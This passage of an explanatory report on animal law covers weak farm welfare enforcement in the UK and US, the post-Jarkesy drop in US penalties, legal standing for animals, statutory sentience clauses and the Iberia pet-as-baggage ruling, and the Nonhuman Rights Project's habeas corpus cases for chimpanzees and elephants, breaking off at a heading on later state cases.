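Farms in England need a licence only if they open to the public, and the Animal Sentience Committee described welfare inspections of farms as rare. Inspectors choose farms by risk, using factors such as complaints and earlier breaches, so a farm with a clean record may go years without an inspection. The public is also very unlikely to notice problems with animals kept indoors. Inspectors' risk models omit farmed fish and game birds.

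For meat chickens, slaughterhouse vets can trigger an investigation, but the thresholds are very high. One is a rate of diseased or injured carcasses six standard deviations above the mean. If rates followed a bell curve, about one flock in a billion would reach it. Real rates surely don't follow one exactly, but an ordinary bad flock won't come close to the threshold. The other threshold is mortality three standard deviations above an expected 7.37%, together with above-average levels of other problems.

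The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, compiles national figures on farm inspections from freedom of information requests. According to Faunalytics' *Enforcing U.K. Laws To Protect Farmed Animals*, the yearly number of inspections was equal to 2.95% of the number of UK farms in 2018–21 and 2.62% in 2022–23. The share of farms visited was presumably lower, since some farms were inspected more than once. The Animal Law Foundation's *The Enforcement Problem* reports that inspectors found breaches in 31.38% of inspections in the earlier period and 22.16% in the later one. For 2024, the foundation's head, Edie Bowles, gives an inspection rate of 2.2%, with breaches in over a quarter of inspections.

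Bowles adds that authorities prosecuted 2.2% of the breaches they confirmed in 2024, and that more than half of local authorities took no formal action after finding clear breaches. The foundation's earlier prosecution rates (0.33%, then 0.55%) are shares of complaints, so they can't show whether prosecutions rose in 2024. The breach rates probably overstate how common breaches are across all farms, because inspectors visit farms where they expect problems. A farmer may also fix a minor problem after informal advice, without formal action. Even so, a farmer who breaks the rules is unlikely to be inspected and very unlikely to be prosecuted.

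A local authority that seizes neglected cattle must house and feed them until the case ends, including any appeal, and ordinarily can't sell or slaughter them before a court transfers ownership. The Animal Sentience Committee thought the cost could deter local authorities from acting. It also found inconsistent training, poor coordination, and no area of enforcement where cases could be tracked from monitoring to final outcome. Official figures on farm visits stopped in 2017.

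The Animal Sentience Committee recommended a central body to direct enforcement, a licensing system with regular inspections of all farms, and annual public figures. In its *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025), published in June, the UK government rejected the central body as costly and slow to set up, and put off a decision on licensing. It promised better data and audits of local authorities. It also confirmed that APHA, the national regulator, doesn't formally investigate offences or prepare cases for prosecution. That December, the parliamentary group APGAW still found enforcement "patchy and inconsistent" in *The Four Stages to Better Enforcement* (2025).

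### American penalties before and after *Jarkesy*

The Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, oversaw some 17,500 licensed or registered businesses and institutions in the 2024 fiscal year and carried out about 9,700 inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025). The report also describes a federal audit of dog breeders, in which 80% of the breeders reviewed had at least one violation and APHIS had not inspected 95% of them as its own risk-based system required.

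APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries* show that financial penalties almost disappeared the following year. The agency collected no settlement money from Animal Welfare Act cases in fiscal 2025; all of it came from the agency's other programmes.

| Animal Welfare Act enforcement | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official warnings | 134 | 275 |
| Penalties from settlements | $461,675 | $0 |
| Penalties from administrative orders | $606,583 | $5,500 |
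| Licences suspended or revoked | 16 | 3 |

On 27 June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission can't use in-house judges to impose fines for securities fraud, because the accused has a right to a jury. The Department of Agriculture also uses in-house judges. The Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, counted 63 fines in the department's published records for the 14 months before the ruling and five for the 14 months after, according to Faunalytics' *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States*.

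*Jarkesy* is probably the main cause of the drop in fines, though the study shows only a correlation. Fines fell from 38 in the five months before the ruling to four in the seven months after it. Those seven months ended as President Trump returned to office, so the new administration can't explain the initial drop. Warnings rose, which suggests that APHIS was still finding violations but responding to them more weakly. By contrast, settlements and warnings both fell between fiscal 2016 and 2018, from 32 to 10 and from 192 to 44, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Administration Persists with Deconstruction of Animal Welfare Act*. Staff losses may have deepened the recent decline, since the number of inspectors and their supervisors dropped from 130 in fiscal 2024 to 115 by March 2025.

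But the ruling didn't force the department to give up all in-house fines. In fiscal 2025 APHIS still obtained $19,180 in penalties under the Horse Protection Act and successfully defended a $210,000 penalty against someone who moved horses between states without the right papers. Asked about the decline, the department told Courthouse News that it "continues to assess its authorities".

The law on when animal welfare cases require a jury is unsettled. In 2025 a federal district court held that *Jarkesy* doesn't require one in a Horse Protection Act case, according to the losing side's lawyers in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules against horse owner’s constitutional challenge to USDA adjudication structure*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld fines by the telecommunications regulator because nobody has to pay them until the government has won a jury trial, according to the Congressional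 Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). It is still unclear whether the Animal Welfare Act's procedure can meet that condition. The Justice Department has planned more criminal prosecutions, with training for prosecutors and a dedicated team, according to Mondaq's *Federal agencies ordered to prioritize animal welfare enforcement*.

### Would standing for animals improve enforcement?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that animals should be able to sue, through human representatives, to enforce laws that officials neglect. No American legislature has given animals a general right to sue, so there is little direct evidence on whether this would work, but the enforcement record suggests where it might work.

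Lawsuits could help most where officials find a breach but don't act on it, which seems to be common on both sides of the Atlantic. They would help much less with animals that no outsider sees, because a representative needs some evidence before going to court. They would not affect practices the law permits, such as castrating piglets without pain relief in a state that exempts customary farming.

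Legislators could get some of the same benefit by letting more humans sue, as the sonar injunction shows. In federal court, though, a human plaintiff must have an injury, and often only the animal has one. A statute that let the animal sue would avoid this problem. State legislatures have more freedom, because Article III doesn't bind state courts.

In Justice's case, the authorities had already convicted the owner. A successful suit would have paid for the horse's care, and the prospect of a $100,000 claim might deter other owners more than $4,000 in restitution does.

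### Who would speak for the animal?

Any suit in an animal's name needs a human to run it. The usual proposal is for a court to appoint a guardian, as it does for a small child, to decide what would benefit the animal and answer to the court. Oregon's pet trust law already allows something similar. A court can appoint a person to enforce a trust for an animal's care, and Mosiman had set up such a trust for Justice. Connecticut has gone a little further since 2016 by letting judges appoint a lawyer or law student as an advocate in cruelty cases involving dogs and cats.

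The judges in *Justice v. Vercher* reasoned that a horse can never tell a court what it wants, so anyone who claims to represent it is projecting an interest onto it. They saw the choice of the name Justice as a sign of how people might use the animal for their own goals. Judge Smith had raised the same worry in *Naruto*, and PETA's conduct gave him some grounds for it. After a hearing that went badly, PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give 25% of future gross revenue from the photo to charities that protect monkeys in Indonesia. Settling before a ruling could have spared PETA a bad precedent, which mattered more to PETA than to Naruto. The court ruled anyway, and both opinions criticised PETA, according to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*.

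The objection is much stronger for copyright than for neglect. Nobody knows whether a macaque would want royalties, but a horse is plainly better off fed. The Oregon judges accepted that a horse presumably wants minimum care but doubted that it would want to sue for damages. A baby has no wish to sue either, but a guardian can still consider whether the money would pay for treatment.

Choosing the guardian is the harder problem. A legislature could have judges choose, with preference for whoever has cared for the animal. It could also require courts to approve settlements and any damages to be paid into a trust. Mosiman would probably qualify under such rules, but PETA probably wouldn't have qualified to represent Naruto.

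The Oregon Farm Bureau and the state's cattle and dairy associations feared that a win for Justice would expose meat and dairy producers to lawsuits from activists who want to end animal ownership, according to the East Oregonian's *Animals lack the right to file lawsuits, Oregon Court of Appeals says* (2022). Mosiman replied that the ruling would apply only to animals already guaranteed minimum care under Oregon law. Courts can also make losing plaintiffs pay legal fees, as they did in *Naruto* and in *Vercher*, where the owner was awarded $1,500.

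A legislature that still feared too many lawsuits could allow suits only against owners already convicted. That would keep the number of suits small, but it would exclude the breaches that inspectors find and nobody prosecutes, where private suits could add the most to enforcement.

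## What changes when a statute declares animals sentient or "not things"?

Since the late 1980s many legislatures have adopted a sentience clause, a provision in a code, statute, treaty or constitution that declares animals sentient or "not things". Aiwanger (2026), in *Animal Rights Law*, counts 18 jurisdictions with a "not things" provision in their civil codes. Ten of them, including Austria and Germany, declare only that animals are not things. The other eight, including France, Spain, Colombia and Quebec, add that animals are sentient or something similar. Elsewhere the clause is in an animal welfare statute or, for the European Union, in a treaty.

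None of these clauses ends ownership. A clause's practical effect depends mostly on whether the legislature passed more specific rules with it.

### The texts compared

| Text | Do property rules still apply? | Who must do what? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria (1988) and Germany (1990), civil codes: animals are not things | Yes, unless another provision differs | Owners must obey animal protection law |
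| France (2015), civil code: living beings with sentience | Yes, subject to protective laws | The clause adds no duty of its own |
| Quebec (2015), civil code: not things, but sentient beings with biological needs | Yes | A statute passed with the clause makes people care for their animals |
| Colombia (2016), Law 1774: sentient beings | Yes, animals remain movable property | Courts can jail people for abuse |
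| Australian Capital Territory (2019), welfare statute: sentient, with intrinsic value | Yes | People in charge of animals owe them care, and courts read the statute in light of its aims |
| Spain (2021), Law 17/2021: living beings with sentience | Yes, where compatible with the animal's nature or protective rules | Owners must ensure welfare suited to the species, and divorce judges must consider a pet's welfare |
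| EU treaty, Article 13 (in force since 2009): sentient beings | It doesn't deal with ownership | EU institutions and member states must pay "full regard" to welfare in certain policies |
| UK (2022), Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act: sentient beings | It doesn't deal with ownership | A committee may report on policy, and a minister must reply |

The German clause shows how most of the civil codes work. In the translation in Global Animal Law's *Animal Welfare Act*, it begins "Animals are not things" and adds that special statutes protect them. But it then applies the rules on things to animals, "with the necessary modifications", unless the law provides otherwise. A German who buys a horse therefore still relies on the law of sale. *Neither persons nor things* (Bernet Kempers, 2021) reports that the Dutch Supreme Court explained a similar Dutch clause in much the same way in 2018, holding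 that lawmakers wanted to change how people treat animals without taking animals out of property law.

Spain rewrote more of its civil code than most countries, and made the ownership of animals more explicit. BOE's *Ley 17/2021, de 15 de diciembre, de modificación del Código Civil* (2021) defines ownership as the right to enjoy and dispose of "a thing or an animal" within the limits of the law. Its preamble accepts that people can generally own and trade animals. But Spanish judges may apply property rules to an animal only as far as those rules fit its nature or the provisions that protect it, which gives them a clearer reason to refuse a property rule than the German wording does.

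Article 13 binds governments, not owners. It applies when the EU and its member states make or carry out policy on agriculture, fisheries, transport, the internal market, research and technological development, or space. They must also respect national laws and customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, which protects practices such as bullfighting. The EU has no general power to pass animal welfare laws (Kotzmann 2020, *Recognising the Sentience of Animals in Law*). It can do so only within a policy area it already controls, such as farming.

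### The UK's Animal Sentience Committee

Article 13 stopped applying in Britain after Brexit, and the UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* partly fills the gap. The Act covers all vertebrates other than humans, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs. Ministers can add other invertebrates with Parliament's approval.

The Secretary of State must maintain an Animal Sentience Committee and appoints its members. The committee can choose any policy that the UK government is developing or carrying out, except on matters devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. It considers whether the government has had "all due regard" to how the policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. It publishes its view and may recommend changes, but its recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, as under Article 13.

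The Secretary of State then has three months to lay a response before Parliament, not counting longer parliamentary breaks. The response can reject everything the committee recommended. The Act only lets the committee say publicly that ministers haven't had due regard to animal welfare. It doesn't directly require ministers to have that regard, and the committee can't delay or block a policy.

### The Iberia ruling

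In October 2025 the EU's highest court decided what Article 13 meant for a passenger who had lost her dog. The passenger, whom the court calls Felicísima, flew with her mother from Buenos Aires to Barcelona on the Spanish airline Iberia in October 2019. Their dog, Mona, was too big for the cabin, so Felicísima checked her into the hold. Mona escaped from her carrier on the way to the plane, and nobody could recover her.

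Felicísima claimed €5,000 for her distress. Iberia accepted liability, but only up to the limit for lost baggage in the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on airline liability. The limit was then 1,131 special drawing rights (an international unit of account) per passenger, or about €1,400. A passenger can raise it at check-in by making a special declaration of interest in delivery, if the airline agrees and the passenger pays any extra charge, but Felicísima hadn't made one.

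The commercial court in Madrid doubted that the limit should apply, because both Article 13 and the Spanish code call animals sentient, and losing a pet hurts people in a way that losing a suitcase generally doesn't. It asked the Court of Justice whether the convention's term "baggage" excludes pets.

In *Asunto C-218/24* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does not, for the following reasons.

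1. The convention doesn't define baggage. The word needs the same meaning throughout the EU, so the Spanish code could not settle the question.
2. In ordinary use, baggage means objects that a traveller takes along. The court accepted this but did not think that it ruled out pets.
3. The convention covers the carriage of persons, baggage and cargo, and nothing else. A pet is not a person and so can't be a passenger. The court concluded that a pet travelling with a passenger is baggage.
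4. This suits the convention's purpose. Airlines must pay for lost baggage without proof of fault, and in return they get a predictable limit. The limit covers emotional as well as financial loss.
5. Article 13 makes animal welfare an objective of general interest, but it doesn't forbid carrying animals as baggage if the airline takes full account of their welfare during the journey.

On this reading, Article 13 governs how people must treat a dog in transit, but not how the law classifies the dog or how much an airline owes for losing her. The ruling settled only the meaning of the convention, and the Madrid court still had to decide the claim.

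In Verfassungsblog's *Sentient Companions Classified As Baggage* (2025), the lawyer Marine Lercier objects that the court's reasoning was circular. The limit on liability exists for replaceable property, so airlines' interest in a limit can't show that a dog belongs in that category. Lercier would have left pets outside the convention's baggage rules and let national courts deal with the owner's grief. Lercier also considers the special declaration a poor remedy because it concerns monetary value and needs the airline's consent.

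The objection to the court's fourth step is fair, but its third step is harder to rebut. If a pet is neither passenger, baggage nor cargo, the convention arguably doesn't cover it, and the owner then loses the right to be compensated without proving fault. *Pets as baggage in air travel* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, notes that baggage status can help owners for this reason. It didn't help Felicísima, because Iberia had already accepted liability and disputed only the amount. Her claim was for her own distress, and nobody claimed anything for what happened to Mona.

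### Custody after divorce

Spain's reform has its clearest effects when couples separate. A Spanish judge can now give the care of a pet to one spouse or both, arrange visits and divide the costs. The judge must consider the family's interests and the animal's welfare, regardless of who owns it. In a 2023 case described by López Sancho in *From Property to Sentient Beings*, a court in Pontevedra gave the family dog to one spouse and ordered the other to pay €40 a month for its upkeep, plus half of any exceptional vet bills. Shortly before the reform, a Madrid court had to rely on co-ownership to arrange shared custody of a dog.

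German law has no special rule on pets in a divorce, so courts apply the one on household objects. Aiwanger cites a 2016 decision of the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg for the view that the "not things" clause requires judges to also consider the animal's own interest. On that view, a dog that is used to one spouse's care should normally stay with that spouse, even if the other paid the bills. German courts have disagreed about visiting rights. In 1996 a local court used the clause to support a right to spend time with a dog, but in 2003 an appeal court in Bamberg held that judges had no legal basis for granting such a right.

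The clauses probably did not cause much of this. Courts in several countries considered a pet's interests or its bond with people before their legislatures had passed any clause. In 2000, two decades before Belgium's clause, a Brussels court gave a woman the right to walk her former partner's dog for an hour a week. In 2011, four years before France's clause, a court in Versailles favoured the husband in a dispute over a dog because he had a house with a garden. Bernet Kempers concludes from such cases that the clauses have had little influence on family law and mostly made an existing trend explicit. Similarly, the five American states that had passed pet custody laws by 2021 did so without first declaring animals sentient in a civil code.

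### Debt and abduction

In Spain, creditors can no longer seize a pet for its owner's unpaid debts, though they can still take any income it produces. Owners can't pledge a pet as security for a loan or include it in a mortgage. Germany's code of civil procedure also protects pets from seizure. These rules are specific enough that judges can apply them without deciding what sentience implies.

The Pet Abduction Act 2024, which is separate from the UK's sentience Act, made it an offence in England and Northern Ireland to take a dog or cat from someone's lawful control, with a maximum sentence of five years. Taking a pet was already theft, which carries up to seven years, but courts judge the seriousness of a theft largely by the value of the goods, and most pets would sell for little. The new offence applies whatever the pet is worth, but not when two people who shared a home with the pet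 separate and one of them keeps it. Ministers presented the Act as recognising that pets are sentient, but the offence still depends on a person's right to control the animal.

### Sentencing and cruelty cases

New Zealand added a declaration of sentience to its Animal Welfare Act in 2015, and its courts have since mentioned it in several cruelty cases. The leading one is *Erickson v Ministry for Primary Industries*, in which a slaughterman pleaded guilty to violence against young calves. The Court of Appeal named the recognition of sentience as part of the Act's primary purpose. But when it explained how to judge the seriousness of such crimes, it relied on cases from before 2015 and gave no sign that the declaration had made a difference. Kotzmann found the same pattern in the sentencing of a man who had beaten his son's dog to death.

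*Wallace v RSPCA Auckland*, also from New Zealand, is better evidence that a declaration can matter. The RSPCA wanted permission to sell, rehome or, as a last resort, put down dogs whose owners were awaiting trial. The owners asked the court to wait for the verdict. The High Court refused because it read the statute's rules on disposing of such animals as partly intended to prevent harm to them, and it supported that reading with the Act's stated purpose, including its recognition of sentience. But keeping dogs in kennels until a trial ends is plainly bad for them, so the court might well have decided the same way without the declaration.

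A Quebec judge relied partly on the sentience clause in holding that Montreal had to consider the owner's views before ordering a dog put down. A Quebec appeal court later held that the clause doesn't stop a city from putting down dangerous dogs. But the court also called the clause a "behavioural standard" for people who deal with animals, and that description might influence later cases.

Legislators have used the new status more directly than judges have. When Spain reformed its law on animal abuse in 2023, one of the reasons given in the BOE was that animals had been recognized as sentient in 2021. The reform extended the law to wild vertebrates and raised the usual maximum sentence for killing a domestic animal from 18 months to two years. Colombia put the declaration and new penalties for abuse and abandonment in a single law. According to Contreras in *Sentient Beings Protected by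 Law*, those penalties were the toughest in Latin America.

### Are the clauses only symbolic?

In the 2018 Dutch case, the Attorney General called the Netherlands' clause nothing more than "a symbolic deed of political correctness". One reason for this view, given by the legal scholar Jelle Eric Jansen, is that an owner may do many things to a football that cruelty law forbids anyone to do to a dog. If public law already limits what owners may do to animals, it isn't obvious what "not things" adds.

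The presence or absence of a sentience clause has not predicted whether owners in France, Germany and Spain could be compensated for grief over a dead animal. France's highest court allowed compensation for an owner's grief over a horse in 1962, 53 years before France adopted its clause. Germany's highest civil court refused it in 2012, 22 years after Germany adopted its clause, to a woman who had become ill from shock after a tractor ran over her dog. The clause didn't help her because the legislature had deliberately left out such payments in 1990. Spain now allows them to owners and to anyone else who lives with the pet, but under a separate paragraph written for that purpose.

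Nicole Pallotta of the Animal Legal Defense Fund accepts that practical effects have been small so far. Her *Spain Poised to Recognize Animal Sentience Within Civil Code* argues that even a symbolic law can change social norms and give courts and later legislatures something to build on. She also thinks a declaration works better when it also states what should follow. Oregon's statute, for example, declares that animals feel pain, stress and fear, and that people should care for them in ways that minimise all three.

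Spain's 2023 reform is only weak evidence that a clause can make later laws easier to pass, because a legislature willing to pass the first law might have passed the second anyway. In court, the clauses seem to matter only where a statute is open to two readings. Judges then sometimes cite sentience as one reason to choose the reading that is better for the animal, but they haven't used it to forbid something that a more specific rule allows. Kotzmann calls the Australian Capital Territory's clause "largely symbolic", which seems right for a clause that stands alone but understates a reform like Spain's.

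### Farmed animals

The declarations generally cover cows as well as dogs, but most of the concrete changes apply only to pets. In Spain, these include the rules on seizure, custody and compensation for grief. A farm mortgage there covers the animals only if the farmer and the bank agree to include them. The Spanish code still treats a farm animal's young as the owner's produce, even before birth, as far as animal protection law allows. A buyer of animals for slaughter usually can't claim against the seller for hidden defects.

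Elsewhere, exemptions for farming limit the declarations' effect. Quebec's welfare statute exempts farming that follows generally recognised rules from its duties of care and its ban on causing distress. Colombia's criminal penalties don't apply to accepted practices in breeding animals and producing food. In the Australian Capital Territory, most cruelty offences don't apply to conduct that follows an approved code of practice, and such codes mainly cover farmed animals. The territory specifically bans battery cages, sow stalls and the trimming of hens' beaks, and the exemption doesn't cover those bans. But the territory consists largely of the city of Canberra, so the bans affected few farms.

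The best example of a sentience clause helping farmed animals comes from the EU. In *Zuchtvieh-Export v Stadt Kempten*, the Court of Justice held that if a journey starts in the EU, EU welfare rules on transporting animals apply to the whole journey, including the part outside the EU. The ruling affects animals exported alive over long distances. Kotzmann treats Article 13 as a basis for the ruling, but thinks it is unclear whether the word "sentient" added anything to the duty to pay full regard to welfare.

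There is little sign that the clauses have changed how farmers may keep animals. Kotzmann (2023) notes in *A Typology of Australian Animal Sentience Recognition Provisions* that recognising sentience doesn't in itself require any particular improvement in welfare. Several places with clauses, such as the EU and New Zealand, have comparatively strict farming standards, but public concern for animals could explain both the clauses and the standards. The EU began passing welfare directives in 1974, 23 years before its member states first called animals sentient in a treaty protocol.

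Article 13 has not forced the EU to go further either. The European Commission had promised a broad overhaul of its animal welfare laws, including a response to a citizens' campaign to end caging. By November 2025, Verfassungsblog reported, it had proposed new rules only for transport and for dogs and cats, and its 2026 work programme contained no proposal on cages.

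## How have habeas corpus cases for chimpanzees and elephants fared in the United States?

Cruelty statutes and sentience clauses do not give a captive animal the right to leave a lawful owner. Since 2013, the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), an American organisation founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, has asked state courts to recognise that right for chimpanzees and elephants, which it considers autonomous. It seeks habeas corpus, a court order that makes a custodian justify holding someone. By early December 2026, no US court had freed an animal through habeas corpus. Hawaii's Supreme Court heard the latest case on 9 November and had not yet ruled.

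### How the writ works

Habeas corpus is an old English procedure that the American states inherited. The Nonhuman Rights Project's favourite example is *Somerset v. Stewart*, an English habeas case of 1772. James Somerset was a slave whom Charles Stewart had bought in Virginia and brought to London. Somerset left him in 1771, but Stewart had him seized and locked up on a ship bound for Jamaica.

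1. Someone petitions a judge, alleging that a custodian is holding a person unlawfully. The prisoner needn't do this personally, and Somerset's godparents did it for him.
2. If the petition looks plausible, the judge makes the custodian respond. A writ of habeas corpus, strictly speaking, orders the custodian to bring the prisoner to court. Judges can instead issue an order to show cause, which only requires the custodian to come and explain. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice of the King's Bench, issued the writ, and the ship's captain produced Somerset.
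3. The custodian justifies the detention. A prison would normally point to a sentence. The captain answered that Somerset was Stewart's slave and that Stewart meant to sell him in Jamaica.
4. The judge decides whether that reason is lawful and, if it isn't, releases the prisoner. Mansfield held that slavery was so "odious" that only positive law could support it. He found no English law that let a master ship a slave abroad by force, and he freed Somerset.

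Most habeas corpus petitions for animals have failed before the custodian had to justify the confinement. Orders to show cause are therefore rare enough that the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) celebrates them. A judge who issues one has decided only that the custodian should answer, not that the animal is a legal person or has a right to bodily liberty (the right not to be confined).

### Why the NhRP chose habeas corpus

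Habeas corpus, unlike most lawsuits, lets an outsider act for someone who can't act for themselves. It also concerns the confinement itself, so a zoo can't answer a petition simply by showing that it obeys the welfare statutes. A loss isn't necessarily final, because judges have traditionally been more willing to hear a second habeas petition than a second lawsuit over the same matter, and the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) can also try another state.

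The main attraction of habeas corpus is that judges developed the writ and can arguably extend it without a legislature. Davis (2026), in *Our Case for Elephant Rights in Hawai‘i Continues*, sets out the NhRP's argument for extending it to elephants. The NhRP argues that the common-law right to liberty protects autonomy, that elephants are autonomous, and that confinement that stops them from behaving autonomously therefore violates that right. Davis, an NhRP lawyer, adds that anyone who holds even one legal right is a legal person, so a right to liberty would make an elephant a legal person. Visa Kurki's theory would not support that last step, because it allows a legal thing to hold a right.

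*Somerset* matters to the NhRP partly because Mansfield issued the writ before considering whether Somerset's status as a slave justified holding him. The NhRP wants judges to do the same for an elephant, by ordering the zoo to respond and then deciding the elephant's status at the hearing. The parallel is limited because nobody doubted that Somerset was human, and he left the court free to go where he liked.

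An elephant can't simply be set free in New York, and animals that have spent decades in captivity often can't fend for themselves in the wild. The NhRP therefore usually asks for a transfer to a sanctuary, where the animal would still be fenced in but would have much more space and more choice about how to spend the day.

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) doesn't ask for better conditions where an animal is already held, because that would concede the owner's right to confine it. In its first chimpanzee cases, the NhRP objected to the detention itself. It alleged no breach of the cruelty statutes and expressly disclaimed any request for improved welfare, according to *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026). Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court, wrote the brief to support the elephants in the Hawaii case.

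This position is hard to maintain because a sanctuary also confines animals, so the case for moving one depends on comparing two places. In Hawaii, the NhRP has complained about conditions, including a dirt floor that is hard on the elephants' joints. Courts in New York, Colorado and Hawaii have cited the request for a transfer as a reason to refuse relief. The NhRP replies that judges have long used habeas corpus to move people who can't live alone, such as children, from one custodian to another.

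### The evidence on chimpanzee and elephant minds

The NhRP files sworn statements from scientists with its petitions. In the chimpanzee cases, primatologists wrote that chimpanzees resemble humans in brain development, communication and self-awareness, and can plan, use tools and understand what others are experiencing. One of them, Tetsuro Matsuzawa, had trained chimpanzees to memorise the positions of numerals shown on a screen for a fraction of a second. A young male did better than university students, though people improve considerably with practice. Another, Mathias Osvath, had studied a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo that gathered stones in the morning and threw them at visitors later in the day, which is good evidence of planning.

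The evidence about elephants comes largely from field researchers such as Joyce Poole and Cynthia Moss, who spent decades watching them in Kenya. They and their colleagues report that elephants live in families, recognise the calls of many other elephants, help companions in difficulty and take an interest in the bones of their dead.

Some of the evidence in the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, came from a 2005 mirror test. Researchers painted a white cross on her forehead and let her look in a large mirror. She repeatedly touched the cross with her trunk, although she could see it only in the mirror, which many scientists take as a sign of self-recognition. The two other elephants in the study didn't touch their marks, so the result is stronger evidence about Happy than about elephants in general.

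More recently, the NhRP has added evidence about captivity's effects on the brain. *Elephant Cognition Experts Make the Case for Mari and Vaigai’s Liberty* (Fern, 2026) summarises a brief by the neuroscientists Lori Marino and Bob Jacobs, the elephant welfare specialist Catherine Doyle and a former zoo elephant manager, Lester O'Brien. They argue that chronic stress and dull surroundings can disrupt the neural systems behind emotion, memory, motivation and movement. They say this is why captive elephants rock and sway, which visitors sometimes mistake for dancing. Zoos try to relieve boredom with tyres and feeding devices, but people still decide what the elephant gets and when.

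Rocking and swaying are well documented in captive elephants, but the claims about brain damage are less secure. Much of the damage described in the review article behind the brief is inferred from research on other mammals, and nobody has shown it directly by comparing the brains of captive and wild elephants.

Zoos have seldom needed to rebut the scientific evidence of elephants' autonomy, which Fahey calls "unrebutted". When a zoo asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes that the petition's factual claims are true and considers whether they would justify relief, so the zoo can win without disputing anything about elephants. The Bronx Zoo did dispute that a move would be good for Happy. In Hawaii, the city has had some outside support from the Hawaii Veterinary Medical Association and American Veterinary Medical Association's *Motion for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026). But no US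 court has yet held a full trial of the evidence, with scientists from both sides under cross-examination.

### The main rulings

| Animals | Court | Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy, chimpanzee | New York Appellate Division, Third Department | December 2014 | Unanimous | Petition fails |
| Kiko, chimpanzee | New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department | January 2015 | Unanimous | Petition fails |
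| Hercules and Leo, chimpanzees | New York Supreme Court (a trial court) | July 2015 | One judge | Petition fails after a hearing |
| Tommy and Kiko, second petitions | New York Appellate Division, First Department | June 2017 | Unanimous | Petitions fail |
| Beulah, Karen and Minnie, elephants | Connecticut Appellate Court | August 2019 and May 2020 | Unanimous | Both petitions fail |
| Happy, elephant | New York Court of Appeals | June 2022 | 5–2 | Petition fails |
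| Five elephants at Cheyenne Mountain Zoo | Colorado Supreme Court | January 2025 | 6–0 | Petition fails |
| Seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo | Michigan Court of Appeals | October 2025 | 3–0 | Petition fails |
| Mari and Vaigai, elephants | Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals | January 2026 | 3–0 | Petition fails; state supreme court still to rule |
| Five elephants of the Pittsburgh Zoo | Pennsylvania Superior Court | October 2026 | 3–0 | Petition fails |

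California courts have also ruled against the NhRP, including in a case it filed in 2022 for three elephants at the Fresno zoo.

### The New York chimpanzees

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) filed its first petitions in December 2013, for four chimpanzees in New York State. Among them were Tommy, who lived in a small cage on a used trailer lot in Gloversville, and Kiko, who lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. The trial judges in both cases ruled that a chimpanzee isn't a "person" who can use the writ, though Tommy's judge praised the NhRP's argument and wished it luck.

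The Third Department rejected Tommy's appeal because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. In Kiko's case, the Fourth Department held that habeas corpus isn't available to someone who seeks only a different kind of confinement, so it didn't need to decide whether Kiko was a person. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear either case in 2015.

The NhRP then filed new petitions for both chimpanzees in Manhattan, with additional scientific statements. The judge refused to issue an order to show cause, and the First Department agreed. In May 2018, the Court of Appeals again declined to step in. Fahey, then one of its judges, voted with the rest but wrote separately that the question would have to be faced.

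Hercules and Leo belonged to the New Iberia Research Center in Louisiana, which had lent them to Stony Brook University for research on how chimpanzees move. A first petition failed in 2013. The NhRP tried again in 2015, and on 20 April Justice Barbara Jaffe signed a document titled "Order to Show Cause and Writ of Habeas Corpus". News outlets around the world reported that a judge had recognised two chimpanzees as persons. Jaffe soon crossed out the words "Writ of Habeas Corpus" to make clear that she had only ordered the university to appear and explain itself.

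The university had to defend the detention at a hearing in May, which no custodian in an NhRP case had done before. In July Jaffe denied the petition because the Third Department's ruling on Tommy bound her. She called efforts to win rights for chimpanzees understandable and thought they might succeed one day.

### Elephants in Connecticut and the Bronx

The NhRP's first elephant clients were Beulah, Karen and Minnie, whom a family business in Goshen, Connecticut, hired out for fairs, rides and other events. The NhRP petitioned for all three in November 2017. The trial judge dismissed the petition the next month because the NhRP lacked standing and the petition was "frivolous". A second petition failed too, and the state's appellate court upheld both dismissals.

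The case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, went much further. Traders took her from the wild in Asia when she was a calf, and she arrived at the zoo in 1977. After another elephant died in 2006, the zoo kept Happy apart from its remaining elephants because two of them had attacked and fatally injured her companion, Grumpy. The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) petitioned for habeas corpus on her behalf in October 2018. In November, a judge in upstate New York issued an order to show cause, the first for an elephant, and then transferred the case to the Bronx.

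In the Bronx, Justice Alison Tuitt heard arguments over three days. In February 2020 she called the case for moving the elephant Happy to a sanctuary "extremely persuasive", but dismissed the petition because of the earlier chimpanzee rulings. The First Department upheld her decision that December.

The Court of Appeals then agreed to hear the case, becoming the first state high court in the US to consider habeas corpus for an animal. On 14 June 2022, the majority ruled against Happy, holding that the writ protects the liberty of human beings. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented at length, and they are the only judges who have sided with the animal in any of the appeals in the table. Wilson has since become New York's chief judge, but the majority's ruling still binds the state's lower courts.

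### Colorado, Michigan and Pennsylvania

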